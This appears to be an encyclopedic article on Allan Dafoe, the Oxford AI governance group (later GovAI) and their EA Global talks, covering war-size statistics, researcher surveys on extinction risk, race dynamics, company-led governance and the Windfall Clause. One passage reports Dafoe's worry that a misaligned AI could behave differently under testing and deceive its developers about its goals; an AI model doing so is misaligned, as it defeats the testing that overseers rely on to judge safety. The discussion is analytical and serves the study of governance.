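# Allan Dafoe and the AI governance talks at EA Global, 2017 to 2020

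## The talks, the speakers and the Oxford group behind them

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who helped establish the governance of artificial intelligence as a field of study. AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. In 2017, when very few scholars worked on the subject, Dafoe gave two talks on it at EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement. Colleagues from his research group at the University of Oxford spoke there over the next three years. The speakers all thought AI would matter a great deal, but they disagreed about who should govern it and how strong the case was for devoting careers and money to the problem.

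### The movement and its conference

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. Global poverty and farm animal welfare were among its early causes and remain large ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the EA Global conference several times a year in different cities. Many people attend to decide where to give or what job to take, so the talks are partly meant to recruit them.

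The movement became interested in AI mostly through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, events that would kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because such an event would also deprive every later generation of its chance to live. The academic home of this thinking was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that machines far more capable than people could pose an existential risk.

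Ben Garfinkel, an early member of Dafoe's group, later described the mood of 2016 in *Fireside Chat*, a conversation with the group's project manager, Markus Anderljung. The program AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, and Bostrom's book had turned a good part of longtermist concern towards AI. Yet almost nobody worked on AI safety, the technical effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, and hardly anyone thought about how societies would govern such systems in the long run. Anderljung defined the group's subject very broadly as "everything required to make AI go well that isn't technical AI safety".

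### Dafoe's path to the subject

Dafoe's first academic interest was technological determinism, the idea that technology drives history more than people's intentions do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, he recalled starting a doctorate at Cornell in a department that regarded the idea as a straw man. Scholars there studied how particular people had made particular choices about bicycles or aeroplanes. Dafoe thought this method could not explain big patterns such as the decades of steady growth in computing power. His own explanation was that new technology opens a door and "military economic competition" is what "forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until a competitor gains an advantage from it, and then the group must adopt it too or lose ground.

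He then turned to relations between the great powers. According to the Oxford Martin School's official biography, *Allan Dafoe*, at Yale he studied the causes of the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal states not to fight one another) and the role of reputation and honour in starting wars. He also developed statistical methods for telling causes from correlations, and taught the final statistics course for doctoral students in political science. It is easy to see why AI would attract someone with this background, since rival states might feel forced to adopt it whatever they thought of its dangers.

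Sources differ on when Dafoe moved from Yale to Oxford. The Oxford Martin School puts his Yale professorship before 2016, but Nathan Labenz, the host in Boston, introduced him in 2017 as an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at FHI. The introduction is probably the better evidence because it dates from the time, and if it is right, Dafoe held both posts for a while. By May 2018 he was a senior research fellow in the international politics of AI at Oxford, according to *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

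### The research group, 2016 to 2026

The group appears under four names in the early sources. Labenz told the Boston audience that Dafoe was helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at FHI. The organisation's official history lists the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale in 2016, the Governance of AI Program at Oxford in 2017, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), its present name, in 2018. The last change probably came late that year, since Creighton (2018) was still writing about the Program in *Governing AI* at the end of August. The name changes also explain why the organisation has two founding dates. Its official history gives 2018, while GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts ten years back, to the group at Yale.

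Creighton's article is a useful picture of the group in the year when most of the talks took place. Bostrom and Dafoe directed the Program together. It had grown out of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center, another Bostrom project, which dated from 2015. Its questions fell under three headings:

- the technical landscape, or where AI research might lead and how that would change the problem of governing it;
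- AI politics, or how companies, governments and other groups would pursue their own interests;
- AI governance in a narrower sense, or what a good arrangement for managing advanced AI would look like and which values it should embody.

Under these headings, the researchers followed China's AI strategy, the subject of a report they had published that March, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. They also examined relations between companies and governments, modelled technology races, and tried to map where the world's AI talent and hardware were. Jade Leung, a doctoral student in international relations who worked in the group, told Creighton that the work was at an early stage. Much of it still consisted of framing the questions, and the group had no near-term policy recommendations that it considered solid enough to offer.

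By its own account, GovAI's members still had contact with policymakers. By January 2019, the group claimed on its *About us* page to have an active role in advising governments and industry leaders, and listed appearances at events involving the European Parliament, the UK House of Lords and the US Congress. These claims concern access to policymakers and don't show whether the group influenced them.

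GovAI separated from Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, offered Dafoe a senior role. The university ruled out a dual appointment, and GovAI explained at the time that it could not remain an Oxford research centre unless he had one. The group chose to become an independent non-profit. It had considered this before, partly to escape the university's administration and partly because most of its members already worked elsewhere. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference entry on the movement's discussion site, dates the separation to June 2021. The group relaunched on 29 October.

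GovAI stayed close to effective altruism after it became independent of Oxford. The relaunched group had its office in the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Centre gave it a temporary legal and financial home. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry. So the people who had argued for AI governance at EA Global got their money, their premises and many of their recruits from the community they had addressed. This is common in a young field, but it makes the group's growth weak evidence that its arguments had persuaded anyone outside that community.

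GovAI's research agenda included when states should step in and what legal tools they could use to control AI companies. A reader of the 2021 announcement questioned how GovAI would handle that topic with a DeepMind employee as co-leader. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision concerned, and that no single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, would hold a majority on the board. It later added that it did not take money from private companies.

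Dafoe's formal role shrank. The first plan was for him to be co-leader, but at the relaunch he was president, an advisory position, with Garfinkel as acting director. The biography on Dafoe's own website, from July 2024, still lists him as a trustee, but in November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed him only as an affiliate, not as one of its four directors. That answers much of the worry about him personally. The wider worry, about a research centre whose people move back and forth between it and the companies it studies, remains, because three other GovAI affiliates also work at Google DeepMind and people from GovAI's training programmes went to the company in 2025.

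FHI closed on 16 April 2024, less than three years after GovAI left it. GovAI is now much larger than it was in 2018. It is an American charity with a British subsidiary, and Garfinkel is its executive director. In 2025 its research staff rose from 11 to 17, it opened a London office, and 74 people went through its three-month fellowships, with groups in London and Washington. Its research has also become more practical. It now focuses mainly on the threat that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, and its researchers study, for example, how outsiders could check whether AI companies keep to their own safety policies. Companies and government bodies now ask it for the kind of advice that Leung said the group could not yet give.

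Dafoe has stayed at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had already been informally advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and that he expected to be more useful inside the company, where he could see which decisions they faced. He thinks history's turning points depend heavily on who is present and what ideas they bring. When he gave that interview, he was director of frontier safety and governance, where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models. His team tested these models for dangerous abilities, advised on rules and institutions, and tried to anticipate what more powerful systems would bring. As of November 2026, his title is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance.

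### The talks

Dafoe gave his talk "The AI Revolution and International Politics" in Boston and a second one, "AI Governance", in London. He describes the Boston talk as slightly more introductory. Leung spoke at least twice in 2018, first in San Francisco and then in London. Her London talk is sometimes dated 2019 because its transcript, Leung (2019), *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, came out that April, but her opening remarks show that she gave it in 2018. She also led a workshop with Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, and its transcript appeared as Leung and Baum's *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*.

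The 2018 London conference also included Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the series' main dissent from within. Carrick Flynn, another member of the Oxford circle, spoke the same year. O'Keefe's *The Windfall Clause*, a proposal for sharing out the profits of advanced AI, followed on 23 June 2019. Baobao Zhang, also a member of the group, spoke about public opinion in *How social science research can inform AI governance* at EAGxVirtual 2020, an online conference in EA Global's sister series, EAGx.

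| Speaker | Place and year | Thesis or subject | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Boston, 2017 | Advanced AI could upset world politics, so research on strategy is urgent | Yes |
| Dafoe | London, 2017 | How to prepare for AI's effects on jobs, wealth, power and world order, and steer them | No |
| Leung | San Francisco, 2018 | Any plan for governing AI must include the private companies that lead its development | None known |
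| Leung and Baum | EA Global 2018, city unconfirmed | What to expect of governments and international bodies as AI advances | Yes |
| Flynn | EA Global 2018, city unconfirmed | The young field of AI governance | Unconfirmed |
| Leung | London, 2018 | Private AI labs should lead in the early stages of governance | Yes |
| Garfinkel | London, 2018 | The case for making AI a priority deserves measured scepticism | Yes |
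| O'Keefe | EA Global 2019, city unconfirmed | AI firms should promise in advance to share very large profits | Yes |
| Anderljung and Garfinkel | Probably online, 2020 | The field's justifications still need writing down and testing | Yes |
| Zhang | EAGxVirtual, 2020 | Social science can help those who make decisions about AI | Yes |

The transcript of the fireside chat is undated, so its year is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Anderljung wonders whether the group will be able to bring its fellows to Oxford "this summer" and signs off by telling listeners to stay safe, which suggests the first months of the pandemic.

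Dafoe's list of his recorded talks includes no EA Global appearance after 2017, but the list is selective, so he may have given a later one. People often cite his talk "AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance" alongside the two from 2017, but he gave it to a different audience, at the 2019 Beneficial AGI conference in Puerto Rico. He continued to address the effective altruism movement in writing, publishing an essay on the EA Forum in September 2020 about the opportunity in AI governance and how work on it might have an effect.

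Most of the talks have a text to work from. The important exception is Dafoe's London talk, for which the EA Forum has only a two-sentence summary, a note that no transcript exists yet and an invitation to readers to make one. Any account of what he argued in 2017 therefore has to rely mostly on his Boston talk.

The transcripts are lightly edited and contain errors. In the fireside chat, Garfinkel appears to say that he studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, but according to the biographical note above it, his degrees are from Yale, where he was a founding member of Dafoe's first group. Leung's London transcript credits early work on encryption to "RSI Security Inc.", which must be RSA Security. Neither error affects an argument, but they are a reason not to rely much on the exact wording of a single phrase.

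## Dafoe's case for treating AI as a problem of world politics

Dafoe spent the opening of his Boston talk on war before turning to AI. He asked the audience to imagine a research group that wants to reduce the harm from war and has to choose which wars to study. He thought it would be a mistake to choose the most common kind, such as civil wars that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, because on his charts the two world wars accounted for most of the deaths. Some of his colleagues believed that democracy, capitalism and nuclear weapons had made war between great powers obsolete. He answered that a very small probability is still not zero. People who reason in expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, have to consider the size of the disaster before they dismiss it. He wanted the audience to think about AI in the same way.

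### Wars larger than any yet fought

Dafoe went further, arguing that if the historical pattern continues beyond the wars on record, most of the expected harm comes from wars that kill a billion people or more, although no such war has happened. He described the pattern as very close to a power law, in which the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x raised to the power −α, where the constant α sets how quickly large events become rare.

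Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted this formula to the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he found an α of 1.53. This means that wars at least ten times as large are about 30% as frequent, so each tenfold step up in size adds roughly three times as many expected deaths as the step below it. When α is under 2, the formula gives an infinite average, so a ceiling on deaths has to be set separately. Dafoe's claim follows from the curve if the ceiling is eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive. Wars that kill more than a billion people then account for about 62% of expected deaths, or between 57% and 68% within α's margin of error.

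It is much less clear that the curve holds at that scale. The largest war in Clauset's data is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, and a billion is sixty times that. Other curves, such as the lognormal, can also fit the wars on record but give very large wars a lower probability.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) later gave the extrapolation some support. It used yearly death counts for wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars become large because the fighting escalates. They are not unusually long and do not usually start with intense fighting. Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that yearly deaths will double and a 1% risk that they will rise tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but large wars between states were as likely to escalate further as to subside, which suggests that nothing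 reliably stops them from growing.

However, these yearly figures on escalation came from only 18 wars between states, all after 1945. For the longer period back to 1823, Clauset and colleagues assumed that nothing restrained large wars, and showed that their simulated wars were about the right sizes. This is decent evidence up to the scale of the world wars, but it provides very little evidence about a war that kills a large part of humanity, in which states might lose the ability to go on fighting. The extrapolation is a good reason to study very large wars, though any particular number based on it would be poorly supported.

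The long quiet since 1945 is weaker evidence than it seems for the view, held by Dafoe's colleagues, that great-power war is over. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes, and about 62% of them matched the record of 1940–2003, with five or fewer large wars in 64 years. The pattern would have to continue for about another century before statistics alone could distinguish it from luck. The peace may well have real causes, but the record of wars is not yet enough to confirm them.

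### A thousand expected lives

A war that killed everyone would also prevent all later lives, and Dafoe estimated how many. He assumed that only a billion people live on Earth at any time and that humanity lasts another billion years, which makes a billion billion years of life. If each person lives for a century, that is 10,000 trillion lives, a figure he called quite conservative. He then considered an action that cuts the risk of extinction by one ten-trillionth. That change would be far too small for anyone to detect, but it would save 1,000 lives in expectation, a figure Dafoe left the audience to work out.

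Dafoe warned that such numbers "aren't meant to be taken too seriously" and called them thinking heuristics. He admitted it would be hard to know whether a person's effect was even smaller.

Another difficulty, which Dafoe did not raise, is that the calculation assumes humanity will last a billion years if it avoids the one danger in question. Suppose other dangers carry a 1% risk of extinction every century. Humanity would then last about 100 centuries on average, the future would hold about 100 billion lives, and the same action would be worth a hundredth of one life. The result depends almost entirely on whether people eventually make themselves safe from all other dangers. Dafoe listed protection against other existential risks among the benefits of well-built AI, which would help justify assuming such a long future, but the estimate would then depend on AI going well. Even a correct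 figure would show only that the stakes are high. As Garfinkel objected a year later, that does not mean people have a chance to affect them.

### What AI researchers expected

To show that AI belonged among these dangers, Dafoe first pointed to recent progress. Older AI programs followed rules that people had written, whereas newer ones learned for themselves. One DeepMind system had learned Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who played AlphaGo in 2016, had expected to win by a near-landslide but lost the first three games. Dafoe called this an allegory for humanity, and said he wanted people to have at least a few years' notice before humanity's own "AlphaGo moment". He also extended the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 chart of how much computing power a thousand dollars buys, and found it roughly on track. He said nobody knew how much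 computing power would produce which abilities, but that big things would happen sometime between 2020 or 2025 and 2080.

For more systematic evidence, he turned to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey he had run with Katja Grace and three others. They questioned researchers from NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Each respondent gave three points on a forecast of when machines would be better than people at every task. The team fitted a curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. Opinions varied hugely. Together, the researchers gave a 10–20% chance that such machines would arrive within 10 to 20 years, but they also thought it might take more than a century.

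Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers, includes a result that is hard to reconcile with these forecasts. The team had asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is logically much the same question. The median answer put even a 10% chance 50 years away. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), his group's research agenda, warns in a footnote that the forecasts are not especially reliable, since AI researchers are not experts at forecasting. But he also thought that more careful methods gave similar dates.

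The survey's respondents also estimated how things would turn out if such machines arrived. They assigned most of the probability to good outcomes, but the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Dafoe told the audience that an industry does not often say its own activities carry a 5% chance of human extinction. This slightly overstates the result, since extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome.

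Grace has since repeated the survey, and the 2023 round asked about extinction more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used these results as its benchmark. It asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the question, and even before the event their mean answer was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend.

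The median stayed at 5% over seven years and in a larger sample, so the opinion is steady, but that does not make it an accurate forecast. Karanam, whose team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, argues that such answers are valuable for understanding how researchers perceive risk, not for making predictions.

Dafoe's argument does not depend on the 5% figure being accurate. In his 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he quoted the physicist Leo Szilard on a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi. Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative thing was to play this down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Dafoe sided with Szilard on policy, and a risk of catastrophe several times lower than 5% would still justify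 that kind of caution.

### Why a race would matter

In Boston, Dafoe said that computer scientists and mathematicians could help reduce this risk by working on AI safety, and everyone else could work on what he called AI strategy. By this he meant research on how states, companies and others will and should act as AI advances. But if the danger comes from a machine with badly specified goals, it isn't obvious why political scientists would be much help.

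He answered with a conjecture that he did not attribute to anyone by name. It held that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend) is not that hard if developers have enough time to test the final system, as drug companies test a drug, but almost impossible if they don't. If this is right, the result depends on whether developers have the time and the incentive to test. A race takes away both, which is how a technical problem becomes a problem of world politics. Dafoe quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who feared a "harmful race to the finish" and thought it would be especially hard to prevent between national governments.

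In Boston, Dafoe said only that the conjecture seemed plausible. In the slides for machine-learning researchers, he gave the testing time as two years and listed the conjecture as one of several views of how hard alignment might be, each implying a different role for politics.

| How hard alignment is | What a race would do | What politics would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Not very hard, or engineers must solve it anyway to make a working product | Little harm to alignment | Little, as far as this risk goes |
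| It adds between 10% and 1,000% to the cost of development | Tempt developers to avoid the cost | Make all competitors bear it |
| Not hard with two years of testing, almost impossible without | Take away the two years | Protect the time for testing |
| Nearly impossible, like a moon landing with no test launch | Bring on a failure that even careful developers would struggle to avoid | A halt or a very long delay |

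Dafoe's broad conclusion doesn't depend much on the conjecture, because politics matters unless alignment turns out to be easy. The conjecture mainly affects the remedy, since a couple of years' delay would be enough only if testing solves the problem. Dafoe also asks in his slides whether safety work can go on in parallel with development. If it can, a race does less damage than if most of the work has to wait for the finished system.

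The comparison with drugs is also flawed, because an AI system might behave differently when it is being tested, and a drug does not. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe raised the possibility that a misaligned system could deceive its developers about its misalignment, and that this problem might first appear around the critical period. Two years of good test results would then be poor evidence of safety, unless developers could also find out the system's actual goals.

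He also argued that competition can support safety as well as undermine it. AI assistants that don't do what people want are bad products, so companies already fund a good deal of alignment work. Researchers who cared about safety had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggested that without them, companies might have developed it perhaps two years later. He still considers extra investment in alignment very worthwhile, especially on problems that today's products do not yet have. A race seems most likely to displace work on those problems, because that work earns nothing until the problems appear in products.

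At the end of the Boston talk, Labenz relayed a listener's doubt that two years could be enough, given that people have argued for thousands of years about what is good. Dafoe replied that the conjecture concerned only whether one person who knows what they want could build a machine to pursue it. He said that how to combine many people's preferences and what people ought to want were separate questions, and that the field needed help with them.

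By 2025 he had a better argument, which does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose developers solve only 90% of alignment but know where their systems stop being trustworthy. If humanity can coordinate, it can use the systems within those limits. Now suppose alignment is completely solved but the great powers remain hostile. Each side then has powerful, aligned AI to use against the other, and the result could still be a devastating war. Dafoe therefore called global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition for a good outcome. "Sufficient" is probably too strong, because a body powerful enough to enforce limits on everyone could abuse that power.

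### From a list of questions to a research agenda

Dafoe gave the Boston audience a loose list of things to study. He wanted to know what races between AI developers or between states would look like, and how military AI would affect the balance of power and the stability of crises, particularly if rivals could not tell how capable each other's systems were. He counted five or six AI companies among the world's ten most valuable firms, and wondered what countries without one, such as France or Saudi Arabia, would do. One possibility was "AI nationalism", in which each state builds up its own champion, as China was already doing. He also asked about institutions, from algorithms in criminal sentencing to the voting rules of whatever organisation might one day control a superintelligence.

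The research agenda of August 2018 grouped these questions under the three headings that Creighton described that month. The technical landscape covered the difficulty of safety, along with measuring and forecasting progress. AI politics covered inequality and surveillance within countries and security between them. The security part dealt with races and included a section on how to avoid or end one. The last part, AI ideal governance, also called for positive visions of the future.

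The order makes sense because the danger of a race depends on the technical facts, and designing lasting institutions requires knowing what the powerful actors want. Dafoe tied the parts together with a scenario in which a leading lab realises that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. The field's task was to work out in advance what the lab, its government and everyone else should do.

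The agenda also covers more dangers than the Boston talk, which had concentrated on misaligned superintelligence. It names four routes to catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule much harder to overthrow. It could lead to a great-power war, for example by giving a large advantage to whoever strikes first. A misaligned superintelligence could act against human values. Or competition could slowly force everyone to give up what they value to keep up, an idea that clearly owes something to Dafoe's early work on technology and history.

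His other presentations from these years broadened in the same way. His slides for machine-learning researchers list extreme challenges from near-term AI, including mass unemployment and threats to nuclear stability. In them he also warns against believing that uncertainty makes study useless. In the abstract for his 2018 Stanford seminar, *Governing the AI Revolution*, he wrote that solutions were needed by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". By 2019 he had added policy as a fourth heading, for turning long-term goals into near-term action. He was also working with Remco Zwetsloot on structural risks, which are dangers that arise from the competitive situation itself rather than from accidents or deliberate misuse. This work was closer to what governments could act on than anything in the Boston talk.

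### Whether anyone could stop or limit AI

When asked in Boston what an AI governance board might look like, Dafoe declined to recommend one, but said that any organisation developing advanced AI should have a constitution that commits it to the common good. It should be transparent enough for outsiders to check that it keeps to that constitution, and accountable enough for people to replace its leaders peacefully. He also described a tension between legitimacy and power. Giving every country a vote makes the UN General Assembly legitimate but not very effective, and the actors with real power may reject an ideal plan. His three requirements describe a good institution, but they don't give a company or state in the lead a reason to submit to one.

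The other, blunter question was why the world should not decide to leave AI alone if there is a 5% chance of extinction. Dafoe answered that the benefits, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, were also enormous, and that stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible" even if the trade-off favoured it. He said he could talk a lot more about this, but time was short and he gave no argument.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe used Japan as an example of how competition forces a society to adopt technology. He said the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. Japan kept to its chosen way of life for about two centuries. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon, and within a few decades the country had industrialised.

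The example is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against everyone stopping together, which is what the questioner had asked about. If everyone stopped, nobody would be left to do what Perry did. The difficulty would then be getting every capable state to agree and catching those who cheat. Dafoe took that problem seriously even in the years after Boston. The research agenda has a section on verification and enforcement, and in 2019 he presented lessons from attempts at international control of powerful technology, including that "radical proposals are possible" and that cooperation depends on trust. His remark that a coordinated humanity could use AI only as far as it is safe amounts to a limit on AI. So what he said in 2025 fits better with "very hard without global coordination" than with "infeasible".

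*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes as far as drafting terms for a halt, and accepts that a halt would need coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Dafoe's theory implies the same condition, and the draft does not show that states would meet it.

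## Whether companies or governments should lead

Dafoe's hope for global coordination depends largely on governments, but his colleague Leung thought they were the wrong place to start. In her 2018 London talk, she treated passing laws as only part of governance, which also requires setting benchmarks, sharing information, collecting promises and checking that people keep them. She wanted AI companies to lead while these arrangements were taking shape.

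### The case for the companies

Leung granted that only states can pass laws, and that they exist partly to provide public goods that nobody else will, but she objected to government leadership on practical grounds. Legislators write rules for a technology as it stands, and then the technology changes. Few officials know enough about AI to predict how it will develop, so governments tend either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late. AI's effects also cross borders, beyond any one government's authority.

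She thought AI companies were better placed on every count. They were making the breakthroughs, so their staff would be the first to see what was coming. They already worked across many countries because their suppliers, employees and customers were spread around the world.

It is harder to show that companies would use these advantages for the public's benefit. Leung's argument relied on their desire for profit, not their kindness. Bad regulation is expensive, as American biotechnology firms had found when they faced product bans and export controls, so companies have a financial reason to deal with harms before legislators do. They can also lose customers and staff over protests, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced protests from the public and their own employees over uses of AI. Companies that plan far enough ahead also have a reason to protect social stability, since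 their sales depend on it.

Leung's best precedent was DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order began, on their own initiative, to screen orders for customers who might want to do harm, and by her account screening became US policy a couple of years later. She hoped AI would follow the same sequence, but the 2010 federal guidance on screening was itself voluntary. Her encryption example, in which she credited IBM and RSA with setting early standards, is weaker because IBM's cipher became the American standard in the 1970s after a government agency had asked for proposals.

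Leung added that companies had to lead but could not do the job alone. Their interests can diverge from the public's, they cannot legislate, and independent organisations are often needed to monitor them. She wanted a system that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

Accountability was the least developed part of Leung's argument. When a listener objected that AI labs are not democratic, she replied that it might be worth giving up some democracy for speed and better design. She thought the labs that mattered were few enough for people to lobby their founders one by one, but she had no answer to what the public could do if a lab went wrong. Asked why Google had given in to its engineers over selling AI to the government while Microsoft had not, she said that some companies just don't care about such questions and can get away with it. This is a serious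 concession, because in a race one careless company can put pressure on all the others.

### What governments can do

One online reader of the transcript accused Leung of attacking a straw man, arguing that regulation need not be a set of strict rules. The reader wrote that a government can set broad principles and leave the details to experts from industry and policy. It can also let companies do as they like if they show that they have taken suitable precautions, or make named senior executives legally responsible. The reader's examples included Britain's nuclear regulator.

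A duty to demonstrate safety addresses the worry about pace well, because it doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. It only partly addresses the worry about expertise, because officials still have to tell a sound demonstration from a poor one. Another reader proposed self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their own members, as a natural extension of Leung's view.

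In their 2018 workshop, Leung and Baum discussed existing institutions. Leung was pessimistic about the United Nations and similar bodies because they are very slow and treat states as the main actors, whereas she thought big companies and military and security agencies mattered most in AI. She made an exception for technical standards, which international bodies had set fairly well, and otherwise preferred direct agreements among a few actors. Baum accepted that nearly 200 countries would rarely reach a consensus, but he valued the UN because it can bring rivals together to talk, and talks can produce norms even when nobody can enforce them.

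Leung asked for a case in which such talks had changed what states did. An audience member suggested the Montreal Protocol, which cut emissions of ozone-depleting gases. She replied that complying with it had cost states very little, whereas the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had required expensive changes and largely failed. She said AI would be harder still because so many countries and companies stood to profit from it. Baum thought a treaty could be limited to the kinds of AI that might cause a catastrophe, but Leung doubted that anyone could separate them from the rest.

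The most direct evidence against her view came from a listener who did AI research for a multinational company. The listener's colleagues in India still could not see some of the code because developed countries had agreed on encryption controls decades earlier. So an agreement among only some states can bind a global company, at least when those states write it into law.

Leung's view of governments was also more mixed than the London talk suggests. In the workshop she said that national security agencies were probably more competent than people thought. But she feared that if they heard about the risks of advanced AI, they would see a chance of military advantage, and she urged great caution in approaching them. This objection to government leadership is about what governments want, so more expertise would not resolve it. Baum was less worried, having found officials receptive to a plain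 warning about AI that behaves unpredictably. He thought such a warning was unlikely to push them in a harmful direction.

Two or three years after the talk, a reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with it. Markus Anderljung answered for himself. AI policy had become far more prominent in politics and the media, the European Commission had proposed comprehensive legislation, and people had a better idea of which policies were sensible. These changes made him less inclined to believe that states were ill-equipped and that companies were better placed. He also preferred to judge each area separately. Companies might be best at developing standards for later laws to use, but not at deciding how the United States should update its antitrust rules. He agreed that companies have some incentive to act in the public interest, and that others can strengthen it, but he wasn't sure it outweighs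 their other incentives. Leung could accept much of this, since she had argued only about the formative stage.

### The Windfall Clause

The group's most detailed proposal for a company commitment was the Windfall Clause, which Leung and Dafoe helped to write. Before it had a serious prospect of making enormous profits from AI, a company would sign a binding promise to give part of them away. In his 2019 talk, O'Keefe argued that AI could concentrate wealth in a few firms and, by making cheap labour less valuable, close the route by which many poor countries had industrialised. A tax might also redistribute the profits, but O'Keefe thought individual firms were easier to persuade than political majorities, and money from a clause could cross borders more easily than tax revenue.

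The full 2020 report treats annual profits of about 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) as a windfall. Its example schedule works like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the profit within its band. O'Keefe applied it to a hypothetical company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Slice of the $5 trillion | Amount owed |
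|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing.

Such a promise could conflict with American directors' duty to act in their shareholders' interests. O'Keefe told the audience that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases where shareholders had challenged it, but those cases involved far smaller sums than the clause would. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expect gifts to be "reasonable" and use the tax deduction for corporate giving, which stops at 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A very large windfall would push the payments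 above that level.

O'Keefe answered that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. He compared it to share options, which can be reasonable pay when a company grants them and worth billions later. He estimated the cost for a firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of the windfall in the table and would then owe the same sum every year forever. With a 10% discount rate, he put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. His formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, but the usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A very large company could afford either amount, so the legal argument still holds, but the promise is less like ordinary philanthropy than he suggested.

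Enforcement is the bigger problem, and O'Keefe called it an unsolved one for AI governance in general. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, described the problem in a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagined, with numbers he admitted were made up, a firm with $11 trillion in annual profits that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause, while the clause's drafters might have had $10 million. Under the schedule above, the same firm in the same 2060 economy would owe about $1.7 trillion. It would have much less reason to fight, but it could still outspend the drafters many thousands of times.

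O'Keefe was not very convinced. He replied that a clause could name a few recipients with a strong interest in suing, make the company pay their legal costs, and turn the debt into a security that is easier to enforce.

A law student's analysis of English law, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, found that a company close to a windfall would usually gain by breaking the contract. A judge might dismiss the future profits as speculative and award little in damages. The company could also sell its technology to an outside buyer, and the court would not undo the sale if the buyer acted in good faith. O'Keefe had argued that selling would not help because the price would count as profit. That argument holds if the technology is already producing a windfall, but if the company sells earlier, the price reflects only the chance of one and may fall below the threshold.

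No major AI company had signed by the start of 2025, according to the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), and none is known to have signed since. This fits poorly with Leung's view of company incentives. Signing would have cost nothing so far, since even the world's most profitable company is hundreds of billions of dollars short of the 1% mark, according to the Future of Life Institute's page about the idea. O'Keefe had reported generally positive reactions when the group informally pitched the clause, and OpenAI had helped to fund the work. Companies may have feared that signing would look like boasting about their future size and attract politicians' attention, a risk the 2020 report discusses.

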